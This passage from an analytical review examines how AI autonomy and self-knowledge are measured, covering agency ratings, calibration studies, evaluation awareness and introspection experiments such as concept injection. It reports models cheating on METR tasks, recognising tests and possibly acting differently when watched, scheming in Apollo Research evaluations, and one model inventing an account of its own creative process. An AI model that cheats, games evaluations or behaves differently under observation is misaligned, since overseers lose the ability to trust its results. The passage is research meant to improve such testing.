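| Social | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
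| Self-Awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goals | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Active average | 3.71 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Idle average | 3.86 | 1.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

Hermes, Manus and Claude Code all reach level 4 for using their environment during a task, but their idle levels never exceed 2. Presgraves attributes everything they do when idle to schedules, such as a nightly run that a user has set up. ChatGPT's idle level for cognition is higher than its active level because one of its features does research overnight on a fixed daily cycle.

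These results are plausible, and the distinction between the two kinds of agency is useful. But the comparison between Airi and the rest mixes two kinds of evidence. Someone who lives with a program for eleven months will see things that no product page mentions, and a developer is likely to look for them. Presgraves acknowledges both problems, and that nobody knows how much a second rater would agree.

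### Removing every trigger

For idle periods, Presgraves replaces part of the rater's judgement with an experiment. Level 1 is for content that waits until a user picks it up, level 2 for scheduled work, and level 3 for responses to events, adapted to the context. To reach level 4, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester creates an idle gap, a period with no user prompt, scheduled trigger or event in the environment, and observes whether activity that comes from the system's internal state continues. A system that produces nothing during the gap gets level 3 at most, however well it performs during a task.

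Suppose a companion program messages its user on a Sunday afternoon. It may have had a calendar entry for that time (level 2), or the user's phone may have reported that she had just come home (level 3). The tester deletes the calendar entries, disconnects the phone and waits. If the messages stop, the program was responding to one or the other. This test is better than judging whether the message felt spontaneous, because its result could contradict the developer's claim about the program. However, the definition has no minimum length for an idle gap, so a program that acts once every two weeks could fail a test that lasts one week.

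Presgraves inferred the result for the five systems rated mainly from documentation. Anyone with a copy of Claude Code could check its result by leaving it running for a few days with no schedule.

The test is harder to apply to Airi, which has a timer. A computer program can't run unless something gives it processor time, so a strict reading of "remove all triggers" might exclude any software that wakes at intervals. Presgraves therefore distinguishes a "substrate" from a "rule". A timer is a substrate if it only allocates computing time and the output comes from internal state and can't be predicted from the timer alone. It is a rule if the output can be predicted from the trigger. Airi combines a regular timer with interruptions that its own state sets off, and Presgraves counts the timer as a substrate.

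The distinction is too loose. A server script might run every hour and email the administrator how full the disk is. The timer starts the script, but the figure comes from the server's internal state, and nobody could predict it from the timer. As the distinction is worded, the hourly email could count towards level 4, although Presgraves surely means it to be at level 2. A rater could object that only the number in the email varies, but would then have to decide how much variation is enough.

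A rater also needs to know where the content comes from, which usually means looking at the code. Presgraves says that Airi's ratings rest on observable behaviour, not on knowledge of how the program works. But the claim that its timer only allocates computing time is about how the program works, and an outsider who could only chat with the program couldn't confirm it.

Much of Airi's idle score depends on this claim. Its seven idle levels add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 27, an average of 3.86. Presgraves states that a rater who rejects the distinction would cap the affected idle levels at 2. The paper doesn't list the affected levels, but it describes Airi's idle 4s collectively as dependent on the distinction. If the cap applies to all six, the total falls to 6 × 2 + 3 = 15 and the average to 2.14. Airi would still rank first, but its lead over Hermes would shrink from 14 points to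 2. Each 4 left uncapped would raise the 2.14 average by 2/7, or about 0.29.

The finding that Airi is more self-directed when idle than when active is even less secure, because it depends on a single rating. Presgraves re-scored all six systems on 7 July 2026, then raised Airi's idle level for Goal Formation from 3 to 4 on 16 July, citing capabilities released in June. Before that change, Airi's active and idle totals were both 26 (an average of 3.71).

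### What an average of levels can mean

The averages assume that the steps between levels are equal and that the seven dimensions matter equally. Presgraves concedes that nobody has established either assumption and recommends reading the separate ratings. Unequal steps can reverse a comparison even with the same ratings. Hermes when idle (1.86) appears slightly more self-directed than Siri when active (1.71). If the step from level 2 to level 3 were three times as big as the step from level 1 to level 2, level 3 would count as 5. Siri has one active level 3, so its average would rise to 14/7 = 2.00, while Hermes has no idle level 3 and would stay at 1.86.

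The order of the six systems on either average is more robust, because it stays the same under any renumbering that keeps the levels in order and treats all dimensions alike. Hermes and Manus also stay tied for active work. But renumbering can change the size of the gaps. Airi's active average is 1.29 above that of Hermes, and the gap would be 2.43 if level 4 counted as 6. The averages therefore support the claim that Airi got higher ratings than Hermes, but not the claim that Airi is about one and a half times as self-directed.

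### Predicting one's own success

A user deciding whether to delegate a job to a coding agent probably cares more about whether the agent can predict when it will fail than about what it does while idle. Morris and colleagues proposed testing such predictions by comparing them with actual performance. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early experiment of this kind, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns its answers an 80% chance of being correct. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer did well overall but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

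A user needs an agent's predictions to be calibrated, and also to separate the jobs it will solve from the jobs it will fail. An agent that solves 30 jobs out of 100 and predicts a 30% chance of success every time is exactly right on average, but its predictions don't help a user choose which jobs to give it. A second agent predicts 95% before every job that it solves and 90% before every job that it fails. It is very overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could sort the jobs perfectly. The usual measure of this ability to sort is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second has an AUROC of 1.

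Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python problems before trying them. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before predicting. Every model overestimated itself, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning that their predictions separated the problems they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at separating them, except within the Claude family.

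In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a function. A correct function earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. Each model could do about half of the tasks, so accepting all or none of the contracts would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. But Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which contracts to avoid.

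In a third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and re-estimated their chance of success after every action. Only four were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures after finishing a task than after the first action, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models on 100 tasks that required changes to about four files each. One agent wrote the code, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it would work, either before the attempt or after reading the result:

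| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide. GPT's 0.62 could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75, so the drop after reading the code may be due to chance, although it occurs in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because it wasn't sure of the name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy solution and raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

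They also asked Claude to estimate its chance of success during the work. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that went on to succeed and by 38 on tasks that failed, so if anything it grew more doubtful about the wrong tasks. A rater who looked only at averages might mistake the decline for growing realism.

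### Judging the task or judging oneself

Even an AUROC well above 0.5 wouldn't show that a model has information about itself. Some problems are hard for every model, and a model that can identify them can predict many of its own failures from the difficulty of the problems alone.

The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' second experiment can't show whether a model knows its own abilities or only knows what language models in general find hard. So that each model could do half of the tasks, they used 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. (They adjusted the selection slightly for two models released later.) A model that knew exactly which problems language models find hard, but not which model it was, would have earned the maximum. The other 676 problems, on which the models differed, would have tested self-knowledge better.

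A predictor can do fairly well from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that uses only the problem statement to predict whether agents will succeed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, with an AUROC of 0.786. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.51 to 0.64 in the table, because the benchmarks differ. But it does mean that an agent would need to do considerably better than chance before self-knowledge became the natural explanation. Kaddour and colleagues' three models also agreed in advance, on 87% of tasks, about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their agreement looks more like a shared view of the tasks than separate assessments of each model's own ability.

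Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to remove the influence of difficulty. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, without having to state its confidence. Ackerman measured how closely these decisions followed the model's own results on an earlier baseline test of the same questions, after controlling for subject, question length and other signs of difficulty, including human difficulty ratings where they existed.

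Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, so the model's own record explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation that the signs of difficulty left unexplained. A finer measure, based on how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, gave a best correlation of nearly 0.5. Signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions as well or better, and models sometimes misread them. Several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 used delegation well enough for the team to beat its stronger member, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

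Question difficulty is less likely to explain the results of Ackerman's Second Chance Game. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer, and is told (truthfully or not) that the answer was wrong. It must then give a different one. Knowing that the question is hard doesn't help, because the model has to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman told models that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again, which shows how often they change their answers without being told to. Many models changed more often when told they were wrong. He then checked whether they were guessing at random, picking implausible options or behaving more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain. Even the best changed their answers only about half as often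 as they should have.

A more direct test is whether a model predicts its own results better than another model does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models as each read a question. Each classifier predicted whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's activity or another's. Over the full question sets, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models' results, right or wrong, matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so whatever predicted one model's success would usually predict another's.

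Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% on facts, but still none on mathematics. This makes sense if models retain different obscure facts from training but the same mathematics is hard for all of them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which covers 38 tasks, similarly reports that self-assessments predict success better when a task involves recalling facts than when it needs several steps of reasoning.

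Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations of its answers help predict its later behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. These results may be compatible, because a model could have little special information about whether it is right but more about what it tends to do.

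For many users, judging difficulty is enough. If the coding agent declines the hard jobs, it doesn't matter much whether it was assessing the jobs or its own abilities. The difference appears when the system changes. Suppose the company takes away the agent's ability to run tests. The jobs are as hard as before, but the agent will fail more of them. An agent that judges only the job will still predict its earlier success rate. A tester can make this change in an afternoon, and the result would bear on both the claim that the information comes from the system's own state and the claim that the system revises it.

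An accurate prediction also has to affect what the agent does. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, the models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success, so their bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) found a gap between recognising an obstacle and responding to it. In 64 tasks where something blocked success, its agents identified the blocker in 54 but met a strict standard for responding to it in only 26. A test based only on the question "Can you do this?" would have rated these agents much too highly.

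### One model, several scores

A behavioural test also measures the set-up around the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Both scores are valid, but each applies to Astra with a particular harness, so a company that deploys it with a third harness can't assume it will get either result.

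Changing the scoring rule can matter just as much, even when the system stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The figures range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven working weeks. Someone who wants to know what the model could achieve by any means might defend the highest figure, but an employer who wants the job done properly needs the lowest.

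Self-assessments also depend on how the question is worded. Kaddour and colleagues asked some reviewing agents to estimate the chance that a solution was correct and told others to look for bugs first. One failed solution added a missing field to a list of data to fetch from a book database. The reviewer that was only asked for an estimate gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field and gave it 25%. Across all three models, telling reviewers to look for bugs first reduced the share of failed solutions rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%.

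Better calibration doesn't always mean that the new wording brings out more self-knowledge. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on the failures than on the successes, though the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, it fell by about the same amount on both. Lowering all of GPT's original estimates with a formula could have improved its calibration even more. A rater who grades self-knowledge by calibration alone would give GPT a higher level for following a more pessimistic instruction.

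### Knowing that it is a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding agent waits for approval before merging. She builds a fake repository, invents an urgent deadline and leaves the merge command unlocked. If the agent recognises the test and waits, she has learned only how it behaves in tests. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is a particular problem for levels defined by self-modelling. Presgraves's level 3 requires a system to model its present state accurately, and such a system might well notice when it is being tested. The systems with the best claim to the level may therefore be the hardest to test for it.

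Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that were "test". AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means Opus would give the test the higher score in 89% of random pairs of one test and one real conversation. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

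How well a model appears to detect tests also depends on the choice of real conversations and questions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real conversations that the same six models had produced. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like. On average, these conversations scored 0.41 for resembling a test, compared with 0.53 for those of the GPT models and 0.60 for those of the Gemini models, although none came from a test. Differences in style explained most of the gap between models. Which model had produced a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A judge will therefore look better at detecting tests if the sample of real use contains a lot of Claude's writing. Using one fixed set of questions for all the models also lowered AUROC by up to 0.08.

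A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Evidence that models do consider this unprompted usually comes from their written reasoning. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite an evaluation by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to tempt it into scheming. They also cite Anthropic's own report that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. They are also minimum estimates of how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less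 than 1% of the time.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

It is less clear whether the awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that reach different conclusions. Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change to openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the awareness inside the models and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A tester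 therefore can't assume that a model behaves better when it is aware of being tested and lower its score by a fixed amount.

Training can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often in tests but also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. If a company trains its coding agent to wait for approval and the agent waits in every trial, the company can't tell from those trials alone whether it waits only when it recognises a trial.

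## What AI systems report about themselves

The company could also ask its coding agent whether it waits for approval only when it suspects a trial. Asking is easy, and an honest, well-informed answer would settle the question the trials left open. But "No, I always wait" is evidence only if the agent would be less likely to say it when it was false. That might be so if the agent answers by checking something inside itself. If it produces the sentence because its instructions or training data contain similar sentences, it would give the same answer whether or not it was true.

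Language models can draw on two sources when they describe themselves. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing about thoughts and feelings, and their developers train them on descriptions of what they are. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of the first. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do.

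Reports that a developer taught the model to give are harder to catch because they are usually true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without examining its own architecture. To tell introspection from recitation, a tester therefore has to find out what a report depends on as well as whether it is accurate.

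### A scale that models fill in

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) took levels directly from the models' own reports. He built an agent that runs in cycles, keeps a memory between them and can message a human operator, and he told it it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Six models each powered three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. On a loose reading, Opus's runs would meet part of Presgraves's test for level 4, that a system "reflects on its own cognition".

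Szeider then had the models fill in a Phenomenological Experience Inventory. Its ten levels are no experience (1), fleeting sparks (2), unified moments (3), ongoing flow (4), structured field (5), for-me-ness (6), situated self-perspective (7), narrative continuity (8), deep self-presence (9) and full sapience (10). A system at level 4 has a continuous stream of experience with some attraction or aversion, and one at level 10 has experience about as rich as an adult human's. Szeider asked each model to give an "honest self-report" by starting at level 1, moving up to the highest statement that was clearly true, and choosing the lower level if unsure between two.

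Each model rated all 18 runs, which gave 108 ratings. To get a rating from a model that had not produced a run, Szeider switched the model behind the agent after the tenth cycle. The new model inherited the conversation so far and answered as if that history were its own. Each cell below is the average for three runs:

| Rater | GPT-5's histories | o3's histories | Grok 4's histories | Opus 4.1's histories | Gemini 2.5 Pro's histories | Sonnet 4's histories |
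|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated themselves at level 1, and Gemini and Sonnet rated themselves at 8.3. The choice of rater accounts for about half of the variation in this table, and the choice of history for less than a third. Szeider reports a correlation of only 0.23 between raters. The meaning of a score is also slightly uncertain. His text says that at level 5, experiences occur from a perspective, but the models' instructions put this at level 6. Opus's average self-rating of 5.3 falls between the two.

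Grok's ratings are the most revealing, because the same trained network reported no experience with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. Someone could defend both reports by arguing that experience belongs to the whole system, including its history, so Grok has more of it with Sonnet's history. But that defence makes the ratings impossible to check, because no two models in the table would have rated the same system, and no disagreement between them could show that either was wrong.

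Szeider does not claim that any of these systems is conscious or self-aware, and he thinks the most plausible explanation of what they wrote is their training on human writing. The ratings do show that each model answers such questions fairly consistently, so a company that wanted a high level could get one by choosing the right model to fill in the form.

One of the Gemini runs also contains a report that could be checked. The agent predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes about itself instead. It later said it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so, an explanation that no observation could have shown to be wrong.

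### Reading one's own thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They reject Gemini's story about the elephant poem because mimicry of human writers explains it far better, but they accept a second example, which concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

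Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" that "stampeded across flood plains for love", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer, so the report depended on the state it described. Comșa and Shanahan use these examples to clarify the concept, not to measure accuracy, and note that the model's judgement is not always right.

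Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and his report depends on the state of his body, but anyone else in the room could read the same thermometer. They therefore require *privileged access*, meaning that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same resources. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, because people can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

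Song and colleagues repeated the temperature exercise with four GPT and Gemini models, but varied the kind of sentence as well as the temperature. Whatever the temperature was, the models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a sentence meant to be crazy and "LOW" after a factual one. In a second experiment, each model was no better at judging its own sentences than at judging those written by the other models.

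This is good evidence that the models were judging style, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. No model beat chance, whoever wrote the sentences, so the task may simply have been too hard. Temperature is also an unfavourable test case, because the network never receives the number. The software applies it after the network has calculated how likely each next word is.

The two definitions also differ on the coding agent that looks up its approval setting. Its report depends on the setting, which is all that Comșa and Shanahan require, but any other program with the same permissions could look up the setting just as easily, so the agent has no privileged access to it. Privileged access matters to a rater because without it the agent's answer adds nothing to what the rater could have found out directly. It also matters for a level such as Presgraves's level 5, which requires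 "introspective access".

### Against an equally informed outsider

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access experimentally. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer would be if asked to complete a given sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers could check each prediction by giving the model the real prompt in a separate conversation.

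In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind and number of facts about Llama. If Llama's predictions came only from those facts, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well, since it is generally the more capable model. But on new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with an accuracy 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that a model may work out internally what it would say and then report a property of that answer.

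In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training that contained no facts about its new behaviour. The model's predictions about itself then matched the new behaviour rather than the old. But GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 33% of the time before it was trained in self-prediction and 49% afterwards, and models did poorly on questions about long outputs such as stories.

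Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because the two models are very different. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model, so they compared 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

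Song and colleagues measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. One is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to two sentences, such as a correct one and a version with one word changed. The other is to ask the model which sentence is better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. Among 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, they found no such advantage. They found none for predicting the next word in a text either, even when the text was nonsense and had no correct continuation that all models could have learned.

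If two models have almost the same probabilities, a model that can read its own will also match its near-copy's, so the lack of an advantage in matching its own is weak evidence that it can't read them. The low correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities is stronger evidence. It never exceeded 0.25, so the probabilities explained at most about 6% of the variation in the answers. The models' answers about grammar therefore depended mostly on something other than the probabilities they use to write.

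Both results could be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Comparisons of how well models predict their own success at a task have similarly mixed results. Binder and colleagues also found that when retraining changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself kept up with the change. A near-copy given the same retraining might have predicted the new behaviour equally well, so this finding doesn't establish privileged access, but it does support the claim that a system revises its self-model.

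### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a different route. He changed something inside a model himself, so that he knew the right answer, and then asked the model about it. He calls this *concept injection*, and it works as follows:

1. Lindsey asks the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and records its *activations* just before it replies. These are the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer as it works.
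2. He subtracts the average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents the concept of bread.
3. In a new conversation, he explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, he multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply. On control trials he adds nothing.
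5. Another model judges the reply. A success has to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also has to report the thought before mentioning the word, since a model could otherwise notice the word in its own output and work backwards.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, no released Claude model, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect a thought. Opus did not detect injections that were too weak, and if they were too strong, the concept dominated the response, so a model injected with "dust" might describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting an injected thought and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

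Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The injected vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward yes. To test whether the model was claiming to detect a thought only so that it could talk about an injected concept such as bread, he told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The model did much worse when he left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that test, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

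The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine how informative an answer is. Suppose a researcher injects a concept on 100 of 200 trials, and the model reports 20 of the injections and answers "no" on every other trial. Every "yes" is right, but 80 of the 180 "no" answers, or 44%, are wrong. A "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%, so the researcher gains almost no information from it. The same would be true of a coding agent that detected one in five of its own faults and reported that it had found none.

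Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether models use this kind of information without being asked to introspect. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal representations to judge whether a word was intentional.

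This is evidence that information from the model's own state changes what it does next. Such information can also mislead the model, which wrongly claimed Lindsey's word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. This experiment worked best at a different layer, slightly over halfway through the network, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

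### Noticing something without knowing what

Two studies in 2026 repeated concept injection on openly available models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in at most 32% and named the right concept in at most 13%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen control trials.

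When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, their wrong answers should have resembled it, perhaps "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it.

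The models still name the right concept some of the time, but injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it. A model that has noticed something odd may therefore name the concept correctly just because the injection favours that word. In a further experiment, the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, and correct naming dropped dramatically. Lindsey also finds the detection interesting and the naming unsurprising. His 20% is thus better evidence that a model can notice a disturbance than that it can read its own thoughts.

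Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of the apparent detection may not be real. At many layers, models with an injected thought were as likely to report a thought injected into another model as one injected into themselves. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its yes rate for its own injected thoughts was higher at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald believe some of the detection is real, but a rater who didn't ask control questions like these would have overestimated it.

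*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also finds that detecting an injected thought and naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network, and traces the ability to a stage of training. Before being trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, not after training to imitate good replies.

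Training may also teach models to underreport what they can detect. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's internal activity that they associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse requests. A denial can therefore be as much a product of training as a claim to have such states, so GPT-5's modest answers on Szeider's inventory are no more trustworthy than Sonnet's grand ones.

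Detection rates also depend on how the question is asked. When the instructions required a rigid format, with "yes" or "no" after the word "Detection", Gemma's detection rate fell sharply, although the larger Qwen model handled the format. Most raters would want a questionnaire that forces short answers, but it could miss an ability that shows up in free conversation. Li and colleagues list sensitivity to wording and data contamination as common problems in tests of AI awareness. Newer models, for example, may well have read about concept injection during training and learned what a convincing detection sounds like. The control trials protect against this, because a model that was only imitating the published transcripts would report injected thoughts in those trials too.

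*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes the question of privileged access as open and does not claim to settle it for models without special training. It finds some overlap between the parts of a model that report inserted signals and the parts that report naturally arising ones. This partly answers Lindsey's worry about his own method, that no model encounters an injected concept in ordinary use.

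### From a detected word to a level

None of these designs tests all five component claims:

| Design | Component claims it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experience inventory (Szeider) | None, because nobody can check the answers | Levels from 1 to 9 for the same history, depending on the rater |
| Temperature reports (Comșa and Shanahan; Song and colleagues) | Correct; from the system's own state | Reports follow the style of the sentence |
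| Self-prediction (Binder and colleagues) | Holds information; correct; from the system's own state; revised | Succeeds for short answers after special training |
| Grammar and next words (Song and colleagues) | Correct; from the system's own state | No advantage over similar models |
| Concept injection (Lindsey; Lederman and Mahowald) | Correct; from the system's own state | Detects some injections; often fails to name them |
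| Replaced reply (Lindsey) | From the system's own state; changes behaviour | Earlier activations affect whether the model claims a word |

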